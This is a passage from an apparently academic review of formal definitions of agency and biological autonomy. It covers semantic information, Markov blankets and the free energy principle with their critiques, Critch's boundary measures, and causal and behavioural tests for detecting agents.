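Adjusting the measure for size makes it usable for comparisons. Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, calculated A* for groups of species in Tangled Nature, a simulated ecosystem with 1,024 possible species. Each species has a fixed, randomly chosen effect on some of the others. Individuals reproduce more often when the species around them help them, and their offspring sometimes mutate into other species. For each mutation rate, the researchers ran 10,000 simulations of 100,000 generations each.

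At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher for their size than single species did, and groups of five or six scored highest. At a rate of 0.04, groups of three scored highest. At 0.042 and 0.045, close to the point where no stable populations form, single species scored highest. When the researchers gave every interaction the same strength, groups larger than two lost their advantage.

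A group can have a higher A* than its members. If two bits swap values at every step, each has an A* of 0, because its current value does not help predict its next one, but together they have an A* of 2. The result for Tangled Nature is therefore good evidence that the species in a group predict one another. Rajpal and colleagues also regard the groups as units on which evolution acts. That is plausible in their model, where a group's interactions keep its members alive, but the score would be just as high for populations that merely rose and fell in a regular pattern.

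In *Community First Theory*, Ikegami, Kojima and Kashiwagi (2026) measured non-trivial closure (NTIC) in 105 living *Tetrahymena*, which are single-celled swimmers. They filmed the cells in tiny chambers for about 14 hours while one founder divided into eight. They treated a cell's kinetic energy as the system and the average kinetic energy of the other cells as the environment. Soon after division, 97% of cells were "coupled", meaning their NTIC was clearly above zero. In the middle of the cell's life this fell to 38%, and 27% were "information-closed", meaning their movements correlated with those of the other cells but their NTIC was near zero. The information-closed cells moved less like their parents than the coupled cells did. Ikegami and colleagues conclude that the community generates individual differences.

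Their definition of "information-closed" differs from the 2006 one, which required J = 0. When the NTIC is zero, J equals I(S′;E), so J is above zero for any cell whose next movement correlates with the others' movements, and that cell is receiving information from them. The bit that copies its environment also has an NTIC of zero. The comparison with parents is also weak evidence. It rests on 26 information-closed and 37 coupled cells, with p = 0.041 after correction. The test across all the groups gave p = 0.051, just above the usual threshold. Even a firm correlation wouldn't show that the community caused the differences.

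Shadab (2023) uses information theory to define types of closed system for engineers who build intelligent systems. *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025) tries out measures of under-determination and self-determination in the Game of Life.

Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, studies individuality in cellular automata by replacing the contents of a region and following the effects. Prediction alone is not enough because, if an automaton contains two exact copies of a pattern, each determines the other completely, and no measure of their contents can show that they are two individuals. But changing one copy need not change the other's future. A region *transmits* to a later one if a short program can locate the later region and, for at least three quarters of all possible replacements, a short program can recover the replacement from the later region's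 contents. A region is *separated* from a later one if the later region's contents carry almost no information about the replacement.

Doubrovinski proves that systems with identical histories can differ in their individuals, as the two bits flipping in step suggest. Another theorem is that, under a rule based on parity (whether a number is odd or even), a square pattern with sides of q cells splits into four separated individuals by step q. This is an advance on measures that treat one candidate at a time. But transmission requires the rule to carry forward most arbitrary contents, so the pattern contributes little to its own survival. A glider, by contrast, persists because its particular arrangement keeps regenerating itself, where most others would break up. It would probably fail a strict version of the test, since many different replacements would die out and leave the same empty squares.

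### Information that keeps a system going

None of these measures shows whether having information is good or bad for a system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, tried to capture this by measuring what happens to a system when the information is removed. They call the correlation between a system and its environment *syntactic* information, and the part of it that the system needs to keep existing *semantic* information.

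The simplest version of their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a system, an environment, a length of time and the probabilities of their joint starting states.
2. Run the dynamics and measure the system's *viability* at the end, which they define as its entropy with a minus sign.
3. Start again with the correlations scrambled: the system's states are as common as before, and so are the environment's, but each is now independent of the other.
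4. Subtract the second viability from the first. The difference is the value of the information.

One of their examples is a bird that has hidden food in a forest and remembers where. Swapping such birds between forests causes more of them to starve within a year, so their information has a high value. Swapping rocks between fields makes no difference to how fast they crumble. Moving a hurricane to another warm sea also doesn't affect it much within an hour, although a hurricane, unlike a rock, needs a constant flow of energy.

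In an invented example, food is on the left or the right with equal probability, and an animal starts with a correct memory of the side. If it finds the food, it ends in one particular living state. If not, it dies and decays into one of eight equally likely states. With the memory intact, the entropy of the final state is 0. With the memory scrambled, the animal dies half the time, and the entropy is 2.5 bits. The memory therefore adds 2.5 bits of viability, though it holds only 1 bit of information.

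Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble information selectively, because scrambling everything doesn't show which information mattered. They treat some states of the environment as indistinguishable to the system, and look for the most drastic scrambling that doesn't reduce viability. In their example, an animal has 1 useful bit and 1,000 useless bits of information about its surroundings. This scrambling preserves only the useful bit, so the amount of semantic information is 1 bit.

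This is *stored* semantic information, which the system has at the start. *Observed* semantic information is what it picks up later, as a bacterium does when it senses sugar. To measure it, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble the flow from the environment into the system, which is the same J that has to be zero for informational closure. An organism that learns anything through its senses is therefore not closed in the 2006 sense. According to the review *Hybrid Life* (2022), they conjecture that autonomous agents will generally have a lot of both kinds of semantic information.

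The value of information can also be negative. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of a mutant bacterium that senses food but swims away from it, and so would do better if its information were scrambled. The same is true of a bacterium that follows an indigestible chemical until it starves. Under this measure, as in Di Paolo's account but not Gaul's, an organism can be wrong about what is good for it.

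Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist chooses the viability function, which leaves open whether the norm belongs to the system. They argue that the function differs from an arbitrary goal because one can define it for any physical system, and because a system has to exist to pursue almost any other goal. They also hope that it could eventually be derived from the system's dynamics.

However, low entropy is a poor measure of survival. If every animal in the invented case died and ended in the same state, the entropy would be 0 and the measured viability would be perfect. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that low entropy doesn't guarantee survival, and that a system could turn into something else while keeping its entropy low, since a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy. An alternative is to use the probability that the system is still in its viability region, but that requires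 knowing the region. Beer and colleagues have worked it out for a glider, but nobody has done so for *E. coli*.

Even with the right region, the measure doesn't require the system to do anything. For example, parcels of vaccine may be labelled with the addresses of refrigerated stores. If somebody scrambles the labels, the couriers deliver the parcels to the wrong places and the vaccine spoils. By the definition, each parcel has semantic information about its environment, although the couriers do all the work of preserving the vaccine. The measure shows that the vaccine's survival depends on a correlation, but not that the parcel regulates itself by any norm.

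Kolchinsky and Wolpert also discuss choosing the division between system and environment, the length of time and the starting probabilities to maximise semantic information, which might allow a computer to find agents automatically. The calculation would then determine the boundary, but the preference for continued existence would still come from the viability function.

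## Markov blankets as the boundary of a living agent, from 2013

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure still requires someone to choose the system's boundary. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed that the pattern of statistical dependence could determine this boundary. *Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) describes a living thing as a set of internal states that a *Markov blanket* separates from everything outside. Friston argues that anything with such a blanket will appear to model its surroundings and act to preserve itself. This extends his *free energy principle*, which began as a theory of the brain, to living systems in general.

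### Four kinds of state

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in the 1980s as a tool for reasoning with probabilities. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues explain them with a burglar alarm. A neighbour's cat can set off a motion detector, which sets off the alarm. Once you know whether the detector registered movement, learning about the cat doesn't help you guess whether the alarm rang.

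Friston puts a Markov blanket between the inside and the outside of a system, and divides it into *sensory* and *active* states. External states influence sensory states but not active ones, while internal states influence active states but not sensory ones. He suggests that in a cell, the membrane's surface is sensory and the protein filaments that support it from below are active.

If η stands for the external states, μ for the internal states and b for the sensory and active states together, then b is a Markov blanket when

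p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b).

The conditional mutual information between inside and outside is zero given the blanket, but the two sides can still affect each other through the blanket.

### From a blanket to inference

Friston's argument that internal states act as if they infer their causes has six steps:

1. The system is *ergodic*, so over a long enough time the share of time it spends in each state x settles to a fixed value, p(x).
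2. Random noise keeps scattering the system, so something must keep pushing it back towards its usual states. If the *surprise* of a state is ℑ(x) = −ln p(x), the average direction of change is f(x) = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ(x). Γ is the strength of the noise, and Q describes circulation among equally probable states, which Friston compares to a winding mountain path.
3. Internal and active states don't respond directly to external ones, so one can average over the external states. On average, then, the internal and active states move towards combinations of s, a and μ that are common in the long run, where s and a are the sensory and active states.
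4. Each internal state μ stands for a "belief", a probability distribution q(η|μ) over external states. *Free energy* is F = −ln p(s, a, μ) + D, where D measures how far this belief is from the true distribution of η given s, a and μ. D is zero if they match and positive otherwise.
5. The internal and active states also move downhill on F. Steps 3 and 5 can both be right only if the slope of D is zero. Friston concludes that D is at its minimum and that the belief matches the true distribution.
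6. F is never less than surprise, and average surprise is entropy. Actions that keep F low therefore keep the system's states from dispersing. Friston calls this homeostasis and "a simple form of autopoiesis".

The claim is only that internal states *appear* to perform Bayesian inference (working out probable causes from evidence), so a cell doesn't have to calculate anything.

### The primordial soup

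Friston illustrated the argument with 128 simulated "subsystems", loosely modelled on large molecules. Each has a position, a velocity and three electrochemical quantities that fluctuate chaotically. Subsystems influence one another only at short range, repelling strongly when very close and attracting weakly if their electrochemical states agree. A pull towards the centre keeps them together. Friston also prevented a randomly chosen third of them from influencing the electrochemistry of the others.

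To find the blanket, Friston recorded which subsystems had interacted at any time in the last 256 seconds of a 2,048-second run. This gave a matrix A of which subsystems influence which. The matrix B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA links each subsystem to the ones it influences, the ones that influence it, and the ones that influence the same targets. Friston used B to score how strongly each subsystem belonged to the most interconnected cluster, and classified the eight with the highest scores as internal. The other subsystems that B linked to those eight were the blanket, and the rest were external.

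The result looks like a cell, with the blanket surrounding a cluster of eight internal subsystems. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, because when forces act only at short range, the neighbours of any tight cluster will surround it. They also ask why A leaves out the physical forces between subsystems, and point out that a different threshold for counting two subsystems as connected would have produced a very different matrix.

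Friston then tested whether events inside the cluster could predict movements outside it. For 5 of 82 external subsystems, the prediction was better than his best prediction when he ran the external movements backwards. He gives the probability of this happening by chance as 0.00052, but that seems to be the probability for six or more subsystems. For five or more, it is about 0.003. Both figures assume that the 82 subsystems move independently, although they interact.

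In a last test, he stopped the internal, sensory or active subsystems from influencing their neighbours' electrochemistry, and each time the cluster broke up within 512 seconds. This is good evidence that the interactions hold the cluster together, but not that the cluster produces itself. Unlike the 1974 model, which made its own links, the soup starts and ends with the same 128 subsystems.

### Beads on springs

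Three beads in a row show how little a blanket requires. Identical springs join each bead to the next and the two end beads to fixed walls, and a warm liquid jiggles them all. In suitable units, their displacements along the row follow a Gaussian distribution with these matrices:

```
 precision          covariance
 2  -1   0       0.75  0.50  0.25
-1   2  -1       0.50  1.00  0.50
 0  -1   2       0.25  0.50  0.75
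```

For Gaussian variables, a zero in the precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix) means that the two corresponding variables are independent given all the others. The outer beads have a covariance of 0.25 because each pulls on the middle bead and so moves the other. Given the middle bead's position, their covariance is 0.25 − (0.50 × 0.50)/1.00 = 0. The middle bead is therefore a Markov blanket between the outer two, even though the system is not alive.

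Adding a fourth bead gives one each for the external, sensory, active and internal states, in that order. The row is ergodic and its Markov blanket has the required pattern of influences, so it meets the conditions of Friston's 2013 argument.

Friston saw part of this difficulty. He wrote that there are probably uncountably many Markov blankets in the universe, and asked whether this meant that lifelike behaviour is everywhere. He conjectured that living things have blankets of especially low entropy, meaning that they change little. He conceded that a petrified stone has low entropy too, and suggested that living things might differ from it by having the circulating motion that Q describes, because organisms move around among a limited set of states.

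### Pendulums and riverbanks

Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, make the best case for connecting blankets with autonomy. Varela had called it a paradox that an organism must set itself apart from its environment while depending on it for energy and materials. A Markov blanket allows both, because the inside and outside are independent given the blanket but still interact through it. Kirchhoff and colleagues therefore propose the blanket as a statistical formulation of operational closure.

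Kirchhoff and colleagues accept that a blanket alone doesn't make something autonomous. Their example is a pair of pendulum clocks hanging from the same movable beam. The beam transmits small movements between the pendulums, which synchronize, and each pendulum's motion then carries information about the other's. The beam is a blanket, so by Friston's argument each pendulum infers the other. They call this *mere active inference*.

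*Adaptive active inference* also requires a model of the future. The system must compare the consequences of different actions and choose the action with the least expected free energy. For example, an animal that can't swim has to stay away from the edge of a river before it has ever fallen in. Kirchhoff and colleagues relate this capacity to Di Paolo's adaptivity.

The distinction is sensible, but it depends entirely on the model of the future. The pendulum and the animal both have blankets, so the blanket can't explain why only the animal is autonomous. It is also unclear whether a bacterium counts as autonomous. It responds to recent changes in sugar concentration, but nothing suggests that it compares possible futures. One could say that its chemistry embodies a model of what will happen if it keeps swimming, since Kirchhoff and colleagues hold that an organism *is* a model of its surroundings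 and need not contain one. But they also describe each pendulum as a model of the other, so this sense of "model" is too loose without some further limit.

They also argue that blankets are nested, from the parts of a cell up to whole organisms, and that an organism's blanket can extend beyond its skin to parts of its surroundings. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* examines how parts with their own blankets could assemble into a whole with a larger one. *Temporal depth in a coherent self and in depersonalization*, a theory from 2025 about people who feel detached from themselves, uses a diagram with the blanket around the brain. This flexibility suits biology, which has nested units, but it means finding a blanket doesn't determine which unit is the agent.

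### Errors in the derivation

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, checked the 2013 argument line by line. They found that the literature used "Markov blanket" for two different conditions. The first is that external states don't directly change internal or active states, and internal states don't directly change external or sensory states. The second is the independence equation above, which is a condition on probabilities rather than direct influence. They constructed systems that meet each condition without the other.

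They also proved by counterexample that step 5 fails even when both conditions hold. There may be no belief q(η|μ) for which internal and active states move downhill on F. Where there is one, the slope of D has to be zero everywhere, but that doesn't put D at its minimum. Biehl and colleagues showed that D can be as large as one likes, so the "belief" can be very wrong.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021), in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, replied that some of these observations were correct but that none refuted the principle. They conceded that early versions had not stated that the principle applies only when both conditions hold. They also said that the rule for finding a blanket from what influences what doesn't carry over directly to dynamical systems, which undermines the method Friston had used to find one in the soup. On the size of D, they answered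 that approximate inference only needs D to be non-negative. That is true of the mathematics of free energy, but with this answer they give up the claim that the belief must match the true distribution.

Their main repair is to attribute the belief to the *expected* internal state given the blanket, not the actual one. Biehl and colleagues had anticipated this and objected that the expected state depends only on the blanket, so the belief could just as well be attributed to the blanket. The three-bead example supports their objection. The expected displacement of an outer bead is always half that of the middle bead. The middle bead's position accounts for a third of the variance in the far bead's position, while the near bead's actual position accounts for only a ninth.

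### Systems that qualify

It is also easy to build a system with the right pattern of influences and no blanket. Suppose that two slow thermometers follow the temperature of a room, which wanders at random, and that neither affects the room or the other thermometer. With the room's temperature as s and the two readings as η and μ,

ds/dt = −s, dη/dt = s − η, dμ/dt = s − μ,

plus independent noise of the same strength in each. The readings have a covariance of 0.5. Given the room's present temperature, it falls only to 0.25, because both thermometers still reflect how warm the room was a little earlier. The present state of a barrier doesn't reveal its past, and its past affected both sides.

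Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, found the same problem throughout the simplest class of systems they could analyse, linear ones with weak coupling and noise. Exact blankets required special combinations of parameters. The derivation also requires Q to contain no circulation between the four kinds of state, and in these systems that generally required symmetrical coupling, where each side influences the other equally. Springs meet that requirement automatically, but a bacterium doesn't, because a sugar gradient changes the bacterium's course far more than the bacterium changes the gradient.

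Aguilera and colleagues' second objection is that the principle describes average changes, from which we may learn little about what a system does. With the middle bead at b, an outer bead has an expected position of b/2, where the forces on it balance. Its average rate of change is therefore zero for every b, yet its expected position moves whenever the middle bead does. Aguilera and colleagues compare this with saying that a population maximises its fitness on average, which is hardly enough to predict what a particular animal with a particular past will do next.

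The replies concede a good deal. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, work out exactly when a pattern of influences yields a blanket in systems with a Gaussian steady state, including nonlinear ones. They leave to future work whether realistic models meet these conditions. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that earlier papers were ambiguous about how the most likely state moves, but say that the critique misinterprets the relation between surprise and free energy. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) examines two standard models of systems away from equilibrium, as all living things are, and finds that Markov blankets are hard to obtain in them.

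### A property of the model or of the organism

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that finding a Markov blanket in a model of a cell doesn't by itself show where the cell ends. They compare a blanket to a contour line, which helps people read a map but isn't a feature of the mountain. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which belong to a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between organisms and their surroundings. Inferring a Friston blanket from a Pearl blanket requires philosophical premises that the mathematics doesn't provide.

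Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, find the distinction helpful but too sharp, and propose a continuum between treating blankets as useful tools and treating them as real. Another commentary, *There is no “inference within a model”*, is more pessimistic, arguing that neither kind of blanket can settle whether the mind lies entirely inside the organism.

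A defender can point out that the beads' independence is a physical fact, which one could check by filming them, but this fact depends on the choice of variables. If one records only whether the middle bead is left or right of its resting place, the outer beads are no longer independent given that record. Whether there is a blanket therefore depends on what one measures and how finely, and anyone working from a table of measurements must make those choices first.

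### Production, history and death

Enactivists have a more basic objection, which would stand even if the derivation were flawless. A blanket doesn't require the self-production that defines autopoiesis, since the same beads persist throughout. It also isn't a version of operational closure, which concerns processes that enable one another. For example, ionising radiation can damage a cell's DNA without acting through the membrane. Strictly, the inside is then no longer independent of the outside given the membrane's state, but if the cell repairs the damage, its network of processes is as closed as before.

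Some supporters of the free energy principle accept part of this criticism and propose adding precarious closure as a condition to distinguish an organism from a pebble. This would help, but the distinction between living and nonliving things would then come from the added condition.

The steady state is harder to reconcile with biology. Steps 1 and 2 assume that the long-run probability of each state is fixed. The beads fit this assumption much better than any organism does, because organisms develop, learn and age, and what they can do next depends on what has happened to them. Friston limited his 2013 argument to processes lasting seconds to hours, and a cell's chemistry may well be close to steady over a few hours. But steps 1 and 2 use *long-run* probabilities, and every cell eventually dies. Even the toy cell that repairs its own holes eventually bursts, and it is burst for almost all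 of an infinite run.

### Blankets that move

Friston wrote in 2013 that a candle flame can't have a Markov blanket, because gas molecules leave it almost at once and destroy any pattern of interactions. A bacterium also replaces its molecules, but more slowly, so a blanket made of a fixed list of molecules will eventually fail for it too. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* raises the related problem that finding a blanket separately at each moment doesn't determine which blanket at the next moment belongs to the same individual.

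In 2025 Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead published an algorithm for finding Markov blankets whose members change. It takes measurements of many small elements and labels each one, at each moment, as part of an object's interior, boundary or environment. It learns these labels together with rules for how the object as a whole behaves, so an element can enter the object, become part of its boundary and leave again. They tested it on a simulated cell, but also on a burning fuse and Newton's cradle, the desk toy with a row of swinging steel balls.

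This handles turnover and movement far better than the 2013 version. The burning part of a fuse consumes new material as it travels, and the algorithm can follow it as one object. But the algorithm was designed to find objects of any kind, and its success with the fuse and the cradle shows that it doesn't single out those that produce themselves.

### Critch's boundaries

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch used Markov blankets for a different purpose in "Boundaries", a series of online posts. He wanted a concept that would cover cell membranes, skin, garden fences and national borders, for use in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Standard utility theory describes what agents prefer, but not where one agent stops and another begins. Critch argued that respecting such boundaries could help agents with different preferences live together.

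He divides the world into an environment E, a passive boundary P, an active boundary A and an interior V, which he calls the viscera. P corresponds roughly to Friston's sensory states. With a prime marking the next moment, Critch measures two kinds of leak:

- Infiltration is I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P), the information that gets from the environment into the interior and active boundary without going through the boundary's present state.
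- Exfiltration is I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E), the information that gets out of the interior in the same way.

The leaks are zero for a perfect boundary and small for a real one. Since the measures compare one moment with the next, the two thermometers are no longer a problem. Only the room's present temperature passes from one side to the other, so both leaks are zero. The definition also doesn't require a steady state or imply that the interior infers anything.

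The measures suggest that an AI system should not bypass the channels through which a person normally takes in and gives out information. A device that secretly read someone's thoughts from their brain would cause exfiltration. But a lie that someone hears and believes causes no infiltration, because it enters through the ears, which belong to the passive boundary. A rule that only limited leaks would forbid such a device but still allow lying.

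## Agents defined without self-production, and the biological objection, from 2018

Critch's measures can locate the boundary of a cell, a garden or a country, but they don't show whether anything inside it is pursuing a goal. From 2018, several groups of AI researchers asked instead whether a system is well described as pursuing a goal. They mostly took the system's boundary as given and left out how it keeps itself in existence. They started from Dennett's idea of predicting what a system will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it.

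### A device or an agent

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. It describes a *device* by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by the goal it optimises. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device because Newton's laws give its path, whereas the goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The neural network that proposed moves for the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent. As a device it is an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal. A thermostat is borderline because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

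The calculation compares how probable the observed behaviour is under each kind of description. M_d is its average probability over all the device rules under consideration, and M_g is the average over all the goals. If the observer starts with even odds, then

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

To find M_g, the observer works out the best action for each goal in each situation, and allows for an unknown rate of mistakes.

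Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons. A device chooses each move from two facts: what is in the square ahead, and which way it moved last. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, and so 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible rules. The published likelihoods give these odds:

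| Path of the triangle | Approximate odds |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Hundreds of millions to 1 for a device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 12 to 1 for a device |
| Heads for magenta, then turns and goes to green | 700 trillion to 1 for an agent if goals can change, a trillion to 1 for a device if they can't |

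In the last row, the path is the same in both calculations, but the conclusion reverses because the observer has added agents that change their minds. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer's choice of agents and call the probability subjective.

A more general version considers every computable rule and gives shorter programs more weight. But any agent can then also be described as a device, because a device's program can contain a general-purpose planner and a goal. The device description is longer only by the length of the planner, which limits the evidence for agency however cleverly the system behaves. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. They then worry that everything will look like an agent, since the agent description is not penalised for its planning, so they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals. The result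 depends on how these penalties are set.

### A mouse on ice

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that a method based only on what a system actually does may mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe. They instead test whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects and it had a chance to find out. The rock fails this test because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

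Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. By going right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and by going left, with probability 0.30. Suppose that an experimenter now puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that starts going left has adapted.

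Further experiments separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adapt to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means. The mouse's response to the cheese doesn't depend on anything the cheese leads to, so the cheese is what it wants. If the mouse's choices stop affecting its position, it has no reason to respond to the cheese's location. The choice is therefore a *decision*, meaning something that varies because of its consequences.

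Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure built from such experiments finds every decision and every goal in a system, given five assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every change the experimenter makes. No real mouse does that, so the theorem is about ideal agents. The procedure also requires the experimenter to alter each part of the system separately, which is much easier in a software simulation than in a natural system such as a pond.

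Under this test, a thermostat alone isn't an agent, because if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The finished program usually has fixed settings and so fails the test, but the training process passes.

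A bacterium guided only by its receptors would also fail this test, because it follows an indigestible chemical until it starves. Its descendants might evolve different receptors, so by this test the agent is the bacterium together with its evolution. Barandiaran and colleagues, by contrast, had used the swimming bacterium as their clearest example of an agent.

A system with fixed settings can still pass the test. Kenton and colleagues point out that one can tell a human in ordinary language that an action's consequence has changed. One can also tell a language model that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, and if it then avoids the command, it has adapted without retraining. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of the test for AI systems under the name "functional agency", to distinguish it from agency that involves experience.

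### Beliefs assigned to a machine

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look inside the system instead. They start from a machine with an internal state m. Each input changes the state, possibly with some randomness, and the state determines the output ω(m). An *interpretation* assigns to every state a belief ψ(m), which is a probability distribution over some hidden variable. The interpretation has to meet two conditions:

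1. After each input, the belief assigned to the new state is exactly what Bayes's rule gives from the old belief and the input.
2. The output is always the best action for the current belief, so ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)), where π* is the optimal policy.

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, defines what counts as best. In this kind of problem, the true state is hidden, actions influence how it changes, and each combination of state and action has a reward.

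They illustrate this with a problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that a hidden variable has the value 1. The machine outputs 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. Starting from 0.5, an input of 2 takes the state to 0.12, just above the threshold. Another input of 2 takes it to about 0.105, and the output changes to 1. Bayes's rule gives the same two numbers in Sondik's problem, and Sondik had shown that this rule for choosing outputs is optimal.

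The beliefs only have to be consistent with one another, so they can be false, and the hidden variable needn't exist. In Friston's theory, by contrast, the model comes from the system's actual environment and can't differ from it. Biehl and Virgo can therefore describe an agent that reasons well from false beliefs about the world, which is an advantage for anyone who wants a definition that allows agents to make mistakes.

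Biehl and Virgo's conditions are very easy to meet. Any deterministic machine with a finite number of states meets them if the hidden variable is an imaginary copy of the machine that receives the same inputs, and the reward is 1 for the output the machine gives in the copy's current state and 0 for any other. The machine's own state always reveals the copy's state, so every belief is correctly updated and every action is optimal. A thermostat, and even a rock treated as a machine with one state, therefore solves some POMDP. This doesn't contradict Biehl and Virgo, who define an agent as a machine *together with* an interpretation, but their definition can't separate agents from other things unless the interpretations are restricted, perhaps by favouring simple ones as Orseau and colleagues do. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), from the same line of research, interprets only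 a system's outward behaviour and ignores its internal state.

The definitions give different answers even for two familiar machines:

| Definition | What it examines | Thermostat | Go network with fixed settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and colleagues | How the system maintains itself | No | No |
| Orseau and colleagues | Observed behaviour | Borderline | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues | Response to changed consequences | Only with its designers | Only with its training |
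| Biehl and Virgo | Internal states, under an interpretation | Yes, under some interpretation | Yes, under some interpretation |

### Choosing a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can settle such disagreements by examining the system more closely. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, as do several of the researchers behind the earlier proposals. They begin with the three conditions of 2009 and split normativity into having goals and adapting in pursuit of them. Each of the resulting four properties, they argue, depends on a choice that somebody has to make first:

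- **The boundary.** A stick in somebody's hand may or may not be part of the person, depending on what the person is doing with it. The example comes from the physicist Niels Bohr.
- **The source of the action.** Whether a system causes its own actions depends on which variables are in the causal model.
- **The goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can have the goal of setting it to 20°. A reward that is always zero fits any behaviour at all.
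- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that maps inputs to actions adapts if any change of output counts. It doesn't adapt if only a change in the rule counts.

Together these choices make up a *reference frame*, and agency exists only relative to one.

Kenton and colleagues had already conceded that the agents identified in a system depend on the variables chosen to describe it. One of their examples is a learning system made of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the reward for each. Two diagrams, one more detailed than the other, describe this system accurately. In the more detailed diagram, the actor and critic are separate agents. The actor's objective is to choose actions the critic rates highly, and the critic's objective is to predict reward accurately. The coarser diagram contains a single agent whose objective is to obtain reward.

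Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and leave a mathematical definition of a frame, and any principle for choosing one, to later work. They make a strong case that every attribution of agency involves choices, but a less convincing one that these choices are arbitrary. Observers in different frames of reference can disagree about a car's speed and still agree about whether two cars collide. Some choices of boundary might similarly reflect something that every observer would find.

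Autonomy theorists think an agent's boundary should go around whatever the system's own processes keep in existence. A person's body heals a cut in the hand but doesn't repair a crack in a stick the person is using, so the stick is outside the boundary, however skilfully the person uses it. Abel and colleagues mention Markov blankets and cuts through a graph as ways of drawing a boundary, but they don't consider self-production.

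Definitions based on self-production still depend partly on the observer. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, points out that even if a system makes its own boundary, researchers have to recognise that boundary, and may do so differently depending on what they are studying. She takes an example from the cognitive scientist Fred Cummins, who reconsidered the case of a kitten warmed by its mother. Barandiaran and colleagues had denied that the kitten was an agent because its mother did the moving. If one treats mother and kitten as a single system, the movement comes from inside it, and it seems to meet all three conditions.

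Montévil and Mossio's definition limits the freedom to count a mother cat and her kitten as one organism. They don't allow a closed set of constraints to consist of two sets that are each closed. The mother's organs maintain one another, and so do the kitten's, so by this rule they are two organisms, one of which needs the other's help. Somebody had to choose the rule too, but once it is fixed, anybody can apply it and get the same answer. That is enough to stop the regress of observers that worried Barandiaran and colleagues.

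### Gliders and eaters

In 2020 Alex Flint defined an *optimising system* as a part of the world that moves predictably towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, despite disturbances. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls back to the bottom wherever one puts it, but a satellite doesn't, because it stays in its new orbit after a knock.

In the Game of Life, one can call a pattern *robust* for a target, within a given set of surroundings, if the game reaches the target from all of them. The glider is like the satellite. A disturbance that doesn't destroy it may send it off in another direction, and it never recovers its old course. The *eater* is like the ball. This small stationary pattern destroys gliders arriving from the right direction and then regains its shape. Whether one glider is approaching or ten, suitably spaced, the grid ends up empty except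 for the eater. By Flint's criterion, the eater is an optimising system and the glider isn't.

Beer's criterion leads to nearly the opposite result. The glider is his model case of a system that keeps producing itself. The eater loses its shape for a few steps whenever it destroys a glider, and it qualifies as an optimiser because it recovers. But Beer and colleagues count any disruption of a pattern's organisation as death, so by their standard the eater dies each time and a new one forms in its place.

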